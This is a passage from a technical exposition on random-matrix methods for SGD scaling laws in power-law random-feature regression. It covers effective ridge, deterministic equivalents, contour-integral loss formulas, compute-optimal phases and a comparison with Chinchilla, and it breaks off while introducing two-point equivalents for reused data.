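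R can replace Q only in expressions linear in Q. For example, the square of R(−1) has diagonal entries of 0.5, but the average diagonal entry of Q(−1)² is 0.604. Because Q² is the derivative of Q with respect to z, differentiating R gives the correct value. *Prediction-Only Distillation* includes a lemma that justifies this step. The loss formulas for one-pass SGD are linear in Q, so they need only one equivalent. Expressions with a fixed matrix between two resolvents, which appear when training reuses its data, need their own equivalent.

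### The effective ridge

For negative z the equivalent has a simple interpretation. Ridge regression, a standard method in statistics, adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights to the loss, and its solution contains the matrix (H + λ)^(-1), which is Q(−λ). Here λ without an index is the strength of the penalty. Define

κ = λ/m(−λ) and df(κ) = Σ_j λ_j/(λ_j + κ)

(This κ is the effective ridge, not the noise feedback of the stability condition.) Inserting z = −λ into the two formulas above turns them into

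Q(−λ) ≃ (κ/λ) (Λ + κ)^(-1)

λ = κ (1 − df(κ)/d)

where ≃ means that the right side is a deterministic equivalent of the left. The random matrix H with ridge λ therefore behaves like the true covariance Λ with a larger ridge κ. In the example with equal eigenvalues, λ = 1 corresponds to κ = 1/0.414 ≈ 2.41.

The degrees of freedom df(κ) are a soft count of the directions with λ_j above κ. A direction with λ_j much larger than κ counts as nearly 1, one with λ_j = κ as 1/2, and one with λ_j much smaller than κ as nearly 0. The second formula relates this count to the width d. If df(κ) is much smaller than d, κ is almost equal to λ and the compression has little effect. When v > d and λ goes to zero, κ approaches the positive value where df(κ) = d, because a model with d weights has only d degrees of freedom.

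For example, take λ_j = j^(-2), d = 100 and v very large. The sum df(κ) is then close to π/(2√κ), and setting it equal to 100 gives κ ≈ (π/200)² ≈ 2.5 × 10^(-4). The data eigenvalue j^(-2) falls to this level at j ≈ 64. Paquette and colleagues point out that α = 1 is exactly solvable. In terms of the effective ridge, their solution amounts to

√κ = π/(4d) + √( (π/(4d))² + λ )

and for d = 100 it gives these values:

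| Ridge λ | Effective ridge κ | Index where j^(-2) = κ | Index where j^(-2) = λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0117 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.0016 | 25 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00042 | 49 | 100 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00027 | 61 | 316 |
| 0 | 0.00025 | 64 | no limit |

At this width, lowering the ridge from 0.01 to 0.001 lets the model resolve many new directions, while lowering it from 0.00001 to 0 adds almost none. We can think of κ as the finest scale of variation in the data that the model can resolve. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* calls it the resolution, or the signal-capture threshold, for covariances estimated from a finite number of samples, where the number of samples takes the place of d.

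A width of 100 resolves only about 64 directions because the random columns of W mix all directions together. About 50 of the 100 degrees of freedom come from the first 64 directions, and the other 50 are spread thinly over the infinitely many weaker ones. A slower decay makes this more costly. For very large v and 2α > 1, κ is approximately

κ ≈ [ (π/2α) / (d sin(π/2α)) ]^(2α)

With α = 0.6, the resolved index is about d/5.2, so a width of 100 resolves only about 19 directions. The effective ridge falls as d^(-2α) in either case. (Paquette and colleagues use the letter κ for a rescaled reciprocal of this quantity, and their κ times d^(2α) is one over the effective ridge.)

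The effective ridge also gives the floor of the loss. As λ goes to zero, λQ(−λ) becomes the projection onto the directions with eigenvalue 0, which training never changes. The equivalent of this projection has diagonal entries κ/(λ_j + κ), with κ from the condition df(κ) = d. The floor is therefore

floor ≈ Σ_j λ_j b_j² κ/(λ_j + κ)

With α = 1, β = 1/2 and d = 100, this loss is about 0.0012, compared with an initial loss of 1.20. A model that used the 100 strongest input coordinates directly, instead of random mixtures, would reach about 0.00005. Most of the difference comes from directions that the random-mixture model resolves well but not perfectly. For example, only a fraction κ ≈ 0.00025 of the first direction's energy remains in the loss, but that energy is so large that the remainder alone is about five times the loss of the model with the 100 strongest coordinates.

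### From the resolvent to the decay factors

The loss at step t involves the survival factors q(μ_i)^t, where q(μ) = 1 − 2ημ + (1 + 1/B)η²μ². A deterministic equivalent for the resolvent gives us 1/(μ_i − z) and not q(μ_i)^t. Cauchy's integral formula from complex analysis supplies the link. For a closed curve Γ, followed counterclockwise, and a function f without singularities inside it,

−(1/2πi) ∮_Γ f(z)/(μ − z) dz = f(μ) if μ lies inside Γ, and 0 if it lies outside

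where i is the imaginary unit. If we multiply the quadratic form aᵀQ(z)a by f(z) and integrate around a curve that encloses all the eigenvalues, we get Σ_i f(μ_i)⟨a, u_i⟩². Any smooth function of the eigenvalues is available in this way from the same resolvent. Choosing f = q^t gives the forcing function, and choosing f = z²q^t with the trace gives the memory kernel. Putting R in place of Q then removes the randomness:

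F(t) ≈ −(1/2πi) ∮ Σ_j λ_j b_j²/(λ_j m(z) − z) · q(z)^t dz

K(t) ≈ −(η²/B)(1/2πi) ∮ Σ_j z²/(λ_j m(z) − z) · q(z)^t dz

Paquette and colleagues give these two formulas as the deterministic equivalent of the loss curve, using their convention for the learning rate. They derive all their results on power-law exponents by evaluating the integrals for large d.

The recipe also applies to training methods other than plain SGD. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) applies it to training on deliberately perturbed inputs. There the quadratic forms depend on the weights, so the deterministic equivalent changes during training and obeys an equation in time. For SignSGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient entries, *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) replaces the survival factor with the exponential of a modified matrix and arrives at the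 same fixed-point equation for m.

The contour integrals need care when computed numerically. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) reports that its theoretical curves were very sensitive to the radius of the contour. In the PLRF formulas, this can happen because the contour has to pass to the left of zero, where q(z) is larger than 1. If it crosses the real axis at −0.01 with η = 0.5, then after 10,000 steps the factor q(z)^t exceeds 10^43 at the crossing. The contributions have to cancel almost completely to leave a loss below 1, and ordinary floating-point numbers carry only about 16 digits, which is too few to compute that cancellation accurately.

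It is safer to shrink the integration contour onto the real axis. This leaves an ordinary integral over the eigenvalue x, with a density that we get from the imaginary part of R just above the axis. To compute the spectrum of H, Paquette and colleagues solved for m(z) with ten Newton steps at each point of a grid with spacing 0.1 d^(-2α) and imaginary part d^(-2α). For α = 1 and d = 100, the grid has about 100,000 points. They compared the result with the average spectrum of 100 random draws of W.

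1. List the data eigenvalues λ_j and target coefficients b_j, and choose d, η and B.
2. Solve df(κ) = d for the effective ridge at λ = 0, and compute the floor from it.
3. Choose a grid of real numbers x from just above 0 to somewhat above the largest eigenvalue, and a small ε. To predict the loss at step t, ε has to be well below 1/(ηt).
4. Solve the fixed-point equation for m at every z = x + iε, and keep the solution with a negative imaginary part. Starting at the largest x, where m is close to 1, and using each solution as the first guess for the next point makes Newton's method more reliable.
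5. Compute the density for the forcing function, (1/π) Im Σ_j λ_j b_j²/(λ_j m − z), and subtract floor · ε/(π(x² + ε²)), which is the blurred contribution of the zero eigenvalues.
6. Compute the density for the memory kernel, −(d x/π) Im m. The sum over j is unnecessary here because the fixed-point equation already expresses the trace of R through m.
7. For each t, integrate both densities against q(x)^t. Adding the floor to the first integral gives F(t), and multiplying the second by η²/B gives K(t).
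8. Check the two stability conditions, set the loss at step 0 to F(0), and solve the Volterra equation forward one step at a time.

Step 8 takes about 50 million multiplications for a 10,000-step run, which is trivial. The procedure involves no random sampling or model training.

### Free probability

Free probability, a theory of random variables that do not commute, leads to the same equations. H = Λ^(1/2)(WWᵀ)Λ^(1/2) is a product of a known matrix, Λ, and a random one, WWᵀ. Roughly speaking, two large matrices are free if the eigenvectors of one are randomly rotated relative to those of the other. Λ and WWᵀ are free because the Gaussian distribution of W is the same in all directions.

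The average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages. The S-transform plays a similar role for the spectra of free matrices. For a matrix A of size v, let t(z) be the normalized trace of A(z − A)^(-1) and let z(t) be the inverse of this function. The S-transform is S(t) = (t + 1)/(t z(t)), and the S-transform of a product of free matrices is the product of their S-transforms. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* derives a stronger statement, the subordination relation, which for the PLRF model reads

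H(H + λ)^(-1) ≃ Λ(Λ + κ)^(-1), with κ = λ S(−df(κ)/v)

where S belongs to the random factor alone. For WWᵀ with Gaussian entries, S(−df/v) = 1/(1 − df/d), and the earlier equation for κ follows.

The advantage of this route is that we can change the random factor without starting the derivation again. Suppose the columns of W are perpendicular to each other, point in random directions, and have lengths chosen so that the average of WWᵀ is still the identity. Its S-transform then gives

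λ = κ (1 − df(κ)/d) / (1 − df(κ)/v)

In the example with equal eigenvalues, v = 2d and λ = 1, this yields κ = 2 and a diagonal entry of 2/3. We can check this directly. Half of the eigenvalues of H are now 0 and half are 2, and the average of 1 and 1/3 is 2/3. In the limit λ → 0 the condition is again df(κ) = d, so perpendicular columns have the same loss floor as Gaussian ones. The floor depends only on the subspace that W reaches, which is a random d-dimensional subspace in both cases. Perpendicular columns can change only how fast the loss approaches the floor.

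The same relation offers a way to measure κ when the data covariance is unknown. The degrees of freedom of H at ridge λ are approximately those of Λ at ridge κ, so the d nonzero eigenvalues of H are enough to estimate κ. In terms of m, the formula is

m(−λ) ≈ (1/d) Σ_i λ/(μ_i + λ)

with the sum over those d eigenvalues. For a real network the weak point is the assumption of freeness. The features that a trained network computes have no obvious reason to be randomly rotated relative to the data.

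*Scaling and renormalization* describes the step from λ to κ as renormalization in the physics sense. In quantum field theory, a particle's effective mass includes the effect of fluctuations around it. Similarly, the effective ridge κ includes the effect of the random matrix's fluctuations. The paper derives κ by expanding the resolvent in a power series, representing each term as a diagram, and dropping the diagrams with crossing lines because they vanish as the matrix grows.

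### Dynamical mean-field theory

A third route never mentions eigenvalues at the start. Dynamical mean-field theory comes from the physics of disordered systems such as spin glasses, and Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, present it for machine learning. They consider N variables h(t) that obey

dh/dt = −Mh + j(t)

with a random matrix M and an external input j(t). The response function R(τ) is the average effect that a small push on a variable has on that same variable after a delay τ. (It is a function of time, unlike the matrix R(z).) For a fixed symmetric M it equals the normalized trace of exp(−Mτ). Its Laplace transform, the integral of e^(-pτ)R(τ) over all delays, is the normalized trace of (M + p)^(-1), which is the resolvent at z = −p. The response function is therefore the resolvent translated into time.

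To find it, Bordelon and Pehlevan add one more variable to the system, where the earlier derivation removed a column. The new variable disturbs each of the others slightly, and the sum of all these disturbances acts back on it after a delay. For a large system the feedback depends only on R. For a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/N, this yields an equation for the Laplace transform r(p),

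p r = 1 + r²

and its solution corresponds to Wigner's semicircle law, a distribution of eigenvalues between −2 and 2. At p = 2.5, for example, r = 0.5, whereas replacing the matrix by its average, zero, would give 1/2.5 = 0.4. Bordelon and Pehlevan compare the semicircle with the eigenvalues of a single random matrix of size 8,000. They also show that the corresponding equations for linear regression contain the Marchenko–Pastur law.

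For PLRF, the translation into time shows what the factor m(z) does during training. Let e_j(t) be the average fraction of the error in direction j that remains after training time t, under gradient descent with very small steps. Its Laplace transform is 1/(λ_j m(−p) + p), and this is equivalent to

de_j/dt = −λ_j e_j(t) + λ_j ∫₀^t A(t − s) e_j(s) ds

A(t) = (1/d) Σ_i μ_i e^(-μ_i t)

where the sum runs over the d nonzero eigenvalues of H. Early in training the integral is small, and the error in each direction shrinks at its own rate λ_j, just as it would without the compression. Later, the integral adds back part of the error that was present at earlier times. This happens because the d weights serve all v directions at once, and a change that reduces the error in one direction disturbs the others. The total area under A is 1, so the second term eventually cancels the first, and e_j stops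 falling at κ/(λ_j + κ). This is the same entry that gave the floor.

For a fixed H this adds insight but no new predictions. The method becomes necessary when the eigenvalues of one matrix no longer determine the loss curve. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that this happens for random features trained on a finite data set, where the test loss can rise and fall in ways that can't be predicted from the spectrum alone. They add a second function, the correlation of the variables at two different times. They also treat deep linear networks, which stack several trained matrices without nonlinearities between them. The matrix that governs the dynamics then changes as the network learns, and the response depends on the time of the push as well as on the delay. We then have to solve for functions of two times instead of one number m for each z. For a run with 1,000 recorded steps, each function is a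 table with a million entries.

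## What loss curves follow for power-law data in one-pass training?

After substituting the deterministic equivalent into the Volterra equation, we can compute the loss curve numerically for any α, β, d, η and B. For a large model, we can also derive the curve by hand, up to constant factors. For power-law data, the integrals for F(t) and K(t) split into a few pieces, and Paquette and colleagues showed that the loss is roughly the sum of four terms. Each term is a power of the training time T = ηt times a power of the width d. The terms come from different parts of the spectrum of H.

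### Three parts of the spectrum

Of the v eigenvalues of H, v − d are exactly zero, and the d positive ones lie between roughly d^(-2α) and 1. For α = 1 and very large v, the lower end follows from the formula for √κ in the previous section. With λ = −x, the square root in that formula becomes imaginary once x exceeds (π/(4d))² ≈ 0.62/d², and an imaginary part means that H has eigenvalues there.

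The largest eigenvalues of H are separate from each other and close to the data eigenvalues j^(-2α). The random W shifts the j-th eigenvalue by a relative amount of order d^(-1/2), while the relative gap to its neighbor is about 2α/j. The eigenvalues therefore stay separate while j is well below √d, and smaller ones merge into a continuous band. At width d = 10,000, roughly a hundred eigenvalues are isolated and thousands are in the band. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws under Low-Rank Feature Map Perturbations* (Tsiolis, 2024) calls the isolated eigenvalues spikes and the band the bulk.

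To see what this does to the loss, we need m(x) for x well above d^(-2α), where m is close to 1. The data have about x^(-1-1/(2α))/(2α) eigenvalues per unit of x. In the fixed-point equation, the terms with λ_j close to x produce an imaginary part, and adding them up gives

m(x) ≈ 1 − i (π/(2αd)) x^(-1/(2α))

apart from a small real correction. The number of data directions stronger than x is x^(-1/(2α)), so the imaginary part is essentially that number divided by the width.

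The density for the forcing function is (1/π) Im Σ_j λ_j b_j²/(λ_j m − x). Data directions with λ_j close to x contribute

x^((2β−1)/(2α)) / (2α)

which is the target energy that the data themselves have at eigenvalue x. The compression has not changed it. In directions with λ_j much larger than x, each term is close to b_j²/m, and the imaginary part of 1/m gives a further contribution of

c x^(-1/(2α)) / (2αd), with c = Σ_j j^(-2β)

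An eigenvector of H with eigenvalue x therefore points mostly along data directions with strength close to x, but it also contains a little of every stronger direction. Paquette and colleagues call these two contributions aligned features and distorted features. For α = 1, roughly 1/d of the strongest direction's energy ends up at much smaller eigenvalues. At d = 1,000 this is 0.1%, but gradient descent removes it far more slowly than the rest, so it can make up most of the loss late in training.

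The paper associates aligned features with the isolated eigenvalues and distorted features with the band. The correspondence is only rough, because the formula for the aligned energy still holds far into the band.

### The floor

The zero eigenvalues produce the floor. In the contour integral for F(t), m(z) is close to −z/κ near z = 0, and a small contour around zero gives the same floor as the projection in the previous section:

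floor ≈ κ Σ_j λ_j b_j²/(λ_j + κ)

Since κ is of order d^(-2α), we can now read off how the floor depends on the width. For directions much stronger than κ, the terms of the sum are just b_j² = j^(-2β), and beyond an index of order d they fall off quickly. If 2β > 1, the sum converges to c and the floor is of order d^(-2α). If 2β < 1, the sum grows as d^(1−2β). Both cases together give

floor ~ d^(-2α + max(0, 1−2β))

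For 2β < 1, the floor comes mainly from directions with an index around d or higher, which the model is too narrow to resolve. It has the same order as the target energy beyond index d, so using random mixtures instead of the d strongest coordinates raises the floor by only a constant factor. For α = 1 and β = 0.25, the floor is about 4.4 d^(-1.5).

For 2β > 1, most of the floor comes from small errors in the strongest directions, and increasing β no longer improves the exponent. With α = 1 and β = 1, the floor is about 4.1/d², while the energy beyond index d is only 1/(3d³). At d = 1,000, the floor is about 12,000 times the loss of a model that uses the 1,000 strongest coordinates.

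### The four-term law

The other terms follow by integrating the densities against the survival factor, which is close to e^(-2xT). The aligned energy gives

aligned term = Γ(q)/(2α) · (2T)^(-q), with q = (2α + 2β − 1)/(2α)

This is the curve that gradient descent would produce without any compression, as derived earlier from the moving cutoff. The distorted energy gives

distortion term = c Γ(1 − 1/(2α))/(2αd) · (2T)^(-(1 − 1/(2α)))

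and this term matters only when 2α > 1 and 2β > 1. If 2β < 1, c is infinite for v = ∞, but only directions stronger than x should enter the sum. With that restriction the distorted energy stays below the aligned energy throughout the band. If 2α < 1, most of the distorted energy lies near the lower end of the spectrum, and its total is of order d^(-2α), so it never exceeds the floor by more than a constant factor.

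For example, under gradient descent without noise, with α = 1, β = 0.75 and d = 1,000, the loss falls as T^(-1.25) until T is about 570. After that, the distortion term is larger and the loss falls only as T^(-0.5), until it reaches a floor of about 6 × 10^(-6) at T ≈ 65,000. The decay exponent in the second phase is 1 − 1/(2α), which doesn't depend on the target.

The fourth term comes from SGD noise. The kernel depends only on the eigenvalues of H, and its density is −(dx/π) Im m, or x^(1−1/(2α))/(2α). Therefore, for α > 1/4,

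K(t) ≈ (η²/B) Γ(2 − 1/(2α))/(2α) · (2T)^(-(2 − 1/(2α)))

The zero eigenvalues contribute nothing because of the factor x. Eigenvector distortion does not appear either, because the kernel depends only on a trace.

To find how the kernel enters the loss, look at the sum Σ_s K(t−1−s) R_s late in training. Noise from the most recent steps contributes about ‖K‖R_t, where ‖K‖ is the sum of K over all delays. (An earlier section called this the noise feedback κ. Here κ is only the effective ridge.) Noise from the first steps has decayed for almost the whole run and contributes about K(t)S, where S is the sum of the losses over those early steps. Solving for R_t gives

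R_t ≈ (F(t) + K(t) S)/(1 − ‖K‖)

The loss takes about 1/η steps to fall substantially from its initial value, so S is of order 1/η when the later losses add little to it. The noise term is therefore of order K(t)/η, which is (η/B) T^(-(2 − 1/(2α))) up to a constant.

The proof substitutes the Volterra equation into itself repeatedly, which gives F plus a series with one term for each round of noise feedback. A slowly decaying kernel makes this series manageable. When several delays add up to a long time, usually one of them is long and the others are short, so every term of the series has the same tail as K itself. Paquette and colleagues use a result known as Kesten's lemma to make this precise. With it they prove that the four-term sum

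L ≈ T^(-q) + d^(-1) T^(-(1−1/(2α))) + d^(-2α+max(0,1−2β)) + (η/B) T^(-(2−1/(2α)))

matches the solution of the deterministic Volterra equation up to constant factors, under restrictions on α, β and the learning rate that a later section covers. That SGD on an actual draw of W follows the deterministic equation equally closely remains a conjecture, which Tsiolis lists as a major limitation of the work.

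For 2α > 1, the noise term decays more slowly than the aligned term exactly when β > α. Gradient descent would then fit the target quickly, and the remaining loss is noise that early errors scattered over all directions. With α = 1 and β = 2, the aligned term falls as T^(-2.5) and the noise term as T^(-1.5). Increasing β further doesn't change the loss's T^(-1.5) decay.

### The line 2α = 1

If 2α > 1, the sum of the data eigenvalues converges, and one learning rate η works for models of every size. If 2α < 1, the sum diverges, and η must shrink as v^(2α−1) for training to stay stable. This is of order d^(2α−1), because v is proportional to d in this case. Paquette and colleagues call the boundary 2α = 1 the high-dimensional line.

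Below the line, wider models train more slowly. Reaching a given T takes d^(1−2α) times as many steps as it would with a fixed learning rate, so for α = 0.4, a model ten times wider needs about 1.6 times as many steps. The noise term starts well below the aligned term because its prefactor shrinks with width, since η/B is of order d^(2α−1). If 2β > 1, the noise term decays more slowly than the aligned term and overtakes it before the loss reaches the floor. If 2β < 1, the loss reaches the floor first.

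The allowed batch sizes also differ. The first stability condition requires γ(B + 1) < 2, where γ = η/B. Above the line, γ is fixed, so only small batches satisfy this condition. Below the line, γ is small, so B can grow until γB is of order 1.

Below the line, the loss of a single run approaches the expected curve as the model grows. Above the line, a few strong directions carry a large share of the variance at any model size, so the loss of a single run keeps fluctuating around the expected curve. The formulas in this section then describe only the expected loss.

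### Choosing the width for a compute budget

One step of SGD takes a number of operations proportional to Bd, so a run of t steps takes f = tBd operations, ignoring the constant. With f fixed, a wider model has a lower loss floor but trains for fewer steps. Paquette and colleagues hold B constant and look for the width that minimizes the loss at the end of the run.

Since only exponents matter here, we can replace the sum of the four terms with the largest term. At fixed f, each term is a power of d, and some rise with d while others fall. The minimum lies at a width where a rising term equals a falling one.

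Take α = 1 and β = 0.25. Distortion and noise play no role here, and the loss is

L ≈ T^(-3/4) + d^(-3/2)

The learning rate is constant, so T is proportional to the number of steps and therefore to f/d. The aligned term then scales as f^(-3/4) d^(3/4), which rises with d, while the floor d^(-3/2) falls. The two are equal when T = d², which corresponds to a budget of f = d³. The best width is therefore of order f^(1/3), and the loss there scales as d^(-3/2) = f^(-1/2).

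With f = 10^9, the best width is about 1,000, which allows a million steps. A model of width 100 would have a loss floor about 32 times higher. A model of width 10,000 would get only 100,000 steps and end with a loss about 5.6 times higher. At the best width, T is of order d^(2α), the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue, so the model trains essentially to completion.

When 2α > 1, 2β > 1 and β > α, the best run stops much earlier. The loss first follows the noise term, then the distortion term and finally the floor:

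L ≈ T^(-(2−1/(2α))) + d^(-1) T^(-(1−1/(2α))) + d^(-2α)

With T = f/d, the noise term rises with d. The distortion term becomes f^(-(1−1/(2α))) d^(-1/(2α)), which falls with d. The ratio of the noise term to the distortion term is d/T, so they meet at T = d. The exponents α and β have dropped out of this condition. It follows that f = d², the best width is f^(1/2), and

L ≈ d^(-(2−1/(2α))) = f^(-(1−1/(4α)))

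At the point where distortion meets the floor, T = d^(2α), f = d^(2α+1), and the loss is f^(-2α/(2α+1)). The exponent 1 − 1/(4α) is larger than 2α/(2α+1) whenever 2α > 1, so this point is always worse. For α = 1, the exponents are 3/4 and 2/3. The same calculation explains the paper's more general finding that training through the distortion part of the curve is never optimal. The distortion term falls with d at fixed f, so a wider model with fewer steps always does better there.

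Paquette and colleagues carry out this analysis for all α and β with α + β > 1/2 and find seven regions, which they group into four phases:

| Phase | Conditions | Terms in the order in which they dominate | Terms that meet at the best width | Best width | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | α > 1/2, β < 1/2 | aligned, floor | aligned and floor | f^(1/(2α+1)) | f^(-(2α+2β−1)/(2α+1)) |
| Ib | α < 1/2, β < 1/2, α + β > 1/2 | aligned, floor | aligned and floor | f^(1/2) | f^(-(α+β−1/2)) |
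| Ic | α < 1/4, β > 1/2 | aligned, floor | aligned and floor | f^((2α+2β−1)/(2D)) | f^(-α(2α+2β−1)/D) |
| II | α > β > 1/2 | aligned, distortion, floor | aligned and distortion | f^(β/(α+β)) | f^(-(2α+2β−1)/(2α+2β)) |
| III | β > α > 1/2 | noise, distortion, floor | noise and distortion | f^(1/2) | f^(-(1−1/(4α))) |
| IVa | 0.293 < α < 1/2, β > 1/2 | aligned, noise, floor | noise and floor | f^(1/2) | f^(-α) |
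| IVb | 1/4 < α < 0.293, β > 1/2 | aligned, noise, floor | aligned and noise | f^((β−α)/E) | f^(-(1−2α)(2α+2β−1)/(2E)) |

Here D = 3α + 2β − 2αβ − 1 and E = 2β − α − 2αβ, and 0.293 is 1 − 1/√2 rounded. Phase Ic is partly conjecture, because for α < 1/4 the kernel has no power law independent of the width and the authors have no sharp bounds on it.

In Phase II, the aligned term equals the distortion term at T = d^(α/β), so the best stopping time falls from d^(2α) at β = 1/2, where Phase Ia ends, to d at β = α, where Phase III begins. For α = 1 and β = 0.75, the best width scales as f^0.43 and the loss as f^(-0.71).

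In Phases Ib and IVa, the optimal width also grows as the square root of the compute budget, but for a different reason than in Phase III. The model again trains to completion, which takes T of order d^(2α). Since η is of order d^(2α−1), this requires T/η = d^(2α) · d^(1−2α) = d steps, so f = d² again. Paquette and colleagues illustrate Phase Ib with α = β = 0.4 and a budget of 10^7. Of the widths they plot, 6,400 gives the lowest loss. At that budget, a model of width 1,600 has already reached its loss floor, while one of width 51,200 has taken only about 200 steps.

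The boundary at α = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293 comes from the noise term. Below the high-dimensional line, widening the model at fixed compute lowers the learning rate, which reduces the noise added per step, but it also reduces T, which leaves less time to remove that noise. Substituting T = f d^(2α−2) makes the noise term proportional to d^((−2α² + 4α − 1)/α). Above the boundary this exponent is positive, so noise grows with width and the best width is the smallest at which the floor does not dominate the loss. Below the boundary the exponent is negative and the best width is larger. For β = 1, the best width jumps from f^0.5 to f^0.63 as α falls below the boundary, although the loss exponent is continuous.

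In Phases I and II, gradient descent on the population loss would reach the same compute-optimal loss, so the model is what limits the loss. In Phases III and IV, SGD noise also affects the compute-optimal loss, and a different optimizer could change the exponents.

Even with SGD, the learning rate matters in Phase IV. At a fixed number of steps, the noise term is proportional to η^(-(1−1/(2α))) when B is constant. For 2α > 1, lowering the learning rate makes the noise term larger, because the slower removal of noise outweighs the smaller injection. The largest stable rate is therefore best in Phases II and III, and also in Phase I, where noise hardly matters. For 2α < 1 the sign reverses. With the best learning rate, all three terms in Phase IV meet at the same point, the subphases IVa and IVb merge, and the loss becomes

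L ≈ f^(-2α(2α+2β−1)/(4αβ+2α+2β−1))

For α = 0.4 and β = 1, this improves the exponent only from 0.40 to 0.42. The optimal learning rate falls as f^(-0.28), while the largest stable one falls as f^(-0.10). A batch size of 1 is optimal in every phase when compute is measured only in arithmetic operations, without accounting for the faster speed of large batches on parallel hardware.

These exponents describe very large models, and convergence to them can be slow near phase boundaries. If β = 1.1α in Phase III, the ratio of the aligned term to the noise term falls only as T^(-0.1), so T must grow by a factor of 10^10 to reduce it tenfold. A small simulation may therefore show Phase II behavior instead. The point α = β = 1/2, where the phases meet and all the terms are comparable, remains unsolved.

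### Why a time term and a width term are not enough

The Chinchilla law has separate terms for model size (d) and the number of tokens, which corresponds to training time (t). Theoretical work on solvable models has used the same form, L ≈ t^(-σ) + d^(-τ). Paquette and colleagues report that the compute-optimal exponents from this form agree with their own only in Phase Ia.

In Phases II and III, the two-term formula leaves out the distortion term, which depends on both d and T. Take α = 1 and β = 0.75 again. Balancing only the aligned term T^(-1.25) and the floor d^(-2) gives T = d^1.6, and so a width of f^0.385 and a predicted loss of f^(-0.77). At that width, however, the distortion term is f^(-0.69). With f = 10^12 and all constants set to 1, the actual loss would be about 8 times the forecast. The formula's width would be about 41,000 instead of the optimal 139,000, but the loss there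 is only 1.8 times the best achievable. The formula is therefore much more useful for choosing the width than for forecasting the loss. In Phase III it also leaves out the noise term, and its forecast is too low by an even larger power of f.

The formula also fails in Phase Ib, even though the loss there has only an aligned term and a floor. The aligned term depends on T = ηt, and η shrinks as the width grows, so the term depends on the width as well as the number of steps. With a fixed learning rate, balancing the two terms would give a width of f^(1/(2α+1)), or f^0.56 for α = 0.4, instead of f^0.5. The same applies to Phases Ic and IV.

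A two-term law can still fit measured losses well over a limited range because its exponents can adjust to the data. The fitted exponents would then be averages over segments with different slopes and would not determine α and β. *Distortion* is not specific to SGD. Paquette and colleagues point out that a term of the same kind appears in a concurrent analysis of ridge regression.

### How close is this to Chinchilla?

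Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so each should grow as the square root of compute. The same rule holds in phases Ib, III and IVa, which together cover a large part of the (α, β) plane. Paquette and colleagues write that this "verifies theoretically the Chinchilla scaling" and suggest that the square root may be universal.

The agreement is interesting because the model was not fitted to language data and the rule does not require a particular α or β. However, it is weaker evidence than the word "verifies" suggests, because several mechanisms can produce an exponent of 1/2. In the fitted Chinchilla law, the exponents of the two terms are close, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens, so balancing the terms gives a model size of C^0.45, where C is the compute. In Phase III, the exponent comes from balancing noise against distortion,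 neither of which appears in the fitted law.

How fast the loss falls is a stricter test. The fitted law implies that the reducible part of the loss falls only as about C^(-0.15). In Phase III the exponent is always above 0.5, and in Phase IVa it is at least 0.29. Of the three phases with a square-root width, only Phase Ib allows an exponent as low as 0.15, which requires α + β ≈ 0.65. There the loss consists of an aligned term and a floor, and the square root depends on a learning rate that shrinks with the width. The comparison is rough, since language models are trained on cross-entropy with other optimizers, but it indicates that the large area covered by the square-root phases is little evidence of which of them, if any, resembles language-model training.

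The model also does not reproduce the earlier recommendation of Kaplan and colleagues to make a network 5.5 times larger for ten times the compute, which corresponds to a width of f^0.74. In the table, the width exponent exceeds 1/2 only in Phases Ic and IVb, where it stays below 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for every β.

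## What changes when the training set is finite and reused?

One-pass SGD needs new examples at every step, but real training sets run out, as Wikipedia did when Chinchilla was trained. Once examples repeat, the model's errors on them no longer represent its errors on new data. The training and test losses then follow different curves, and predicting the test loss requires a new kind of deterministic equivalent.

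A small example shows how training and test loss separate. Suppose an input has two independent features, x₁ with variance 1 and x₂ with variance 0.01, and the label is x₂. The training set is the single example x = (1, 0.1) with label 0.1. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights along the direction (1, 0.1) until they fit this example, at about (0.099, 0.0099). The training loss falls from 0.01 to 0, but the test loss rises from 0.01 to 0.0196 because most of the fitted weight is on x₁, which is unrelated to the label. In a large sample, x₁ and x₂ would be almost uncorrelated, so gradient descent would put little weight on x₁.

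For the general case, let P now stand for the number of training examples, and leave out the compression by W for the moment. The sample covariance is Σ̂ = (1/P) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ. If every step uses the whole training set and the steps are small, the error in the weights after training time T is e^(-TΣ̂) b, and the losses are

training loss = bᵀ e^(-TΣ̂) Σ̂ e^(-TΣ̂) b

test loss = bᵀ e^(-TΣ̂) Λ e^(-TΣ̂) b

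All the matrices in the training loss commute, so it simplifies to bᵀ Σ̂ e^(-2TΣ̂) b, a sum of decaying exponentials that a single resolvent is enough to compute. In the test loss, the true covariance Λ appears between two functions of Σ̂, and it does not commute with Σ̂. In the example above, the upper right entry is 0.001 in Σ̂Λ and 0.1 in ΛΣ̂. The test loss is therefore not a sum of decaying exponentials with positive weights, and it can rise.

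### An equivalent for two resolvents at once

The Laplace transform of e^(-TΣ̂) is the resolvent (Σ̂ + p)^(-1). If we let the two exponentials in the test loss run for separate times T and T′ and transform both, we get

bᵀ (Σ̂ + p)^(-1) Λ (Σ̂ + p′)^(-1) b

Inverting both transforms and setting T′ = T gives back the test loss. We can't replace each resolvent by its own equivalent, for the same reason that the square of R was not an equivalent of Q². Differentiating with respect to p doesn't help either, because Λ is between the two resolvents.

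Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, derived an equivalent for the whole product. It starts from the effective ridge. For each p, solve

p = κ (1 − df(κ)/P)

which is the earlier equation with P in place of d, and set m = p/κ = 1 − df(κ)/P. The equivalent of a single resolvent is then diagonal, with entries h_j(p) = 1/(p + λ_j m). Let κ′ and m′ be the values that belong to p′. For any fixed diagonal matrix M with entries M_j, the two-point equivalent is

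(Σ̂ + p)^(-1) M (Σ̂ + p′)^(-1) ≃ diag( h_j(p) h_j(p′) (M_j + c λ_j) )

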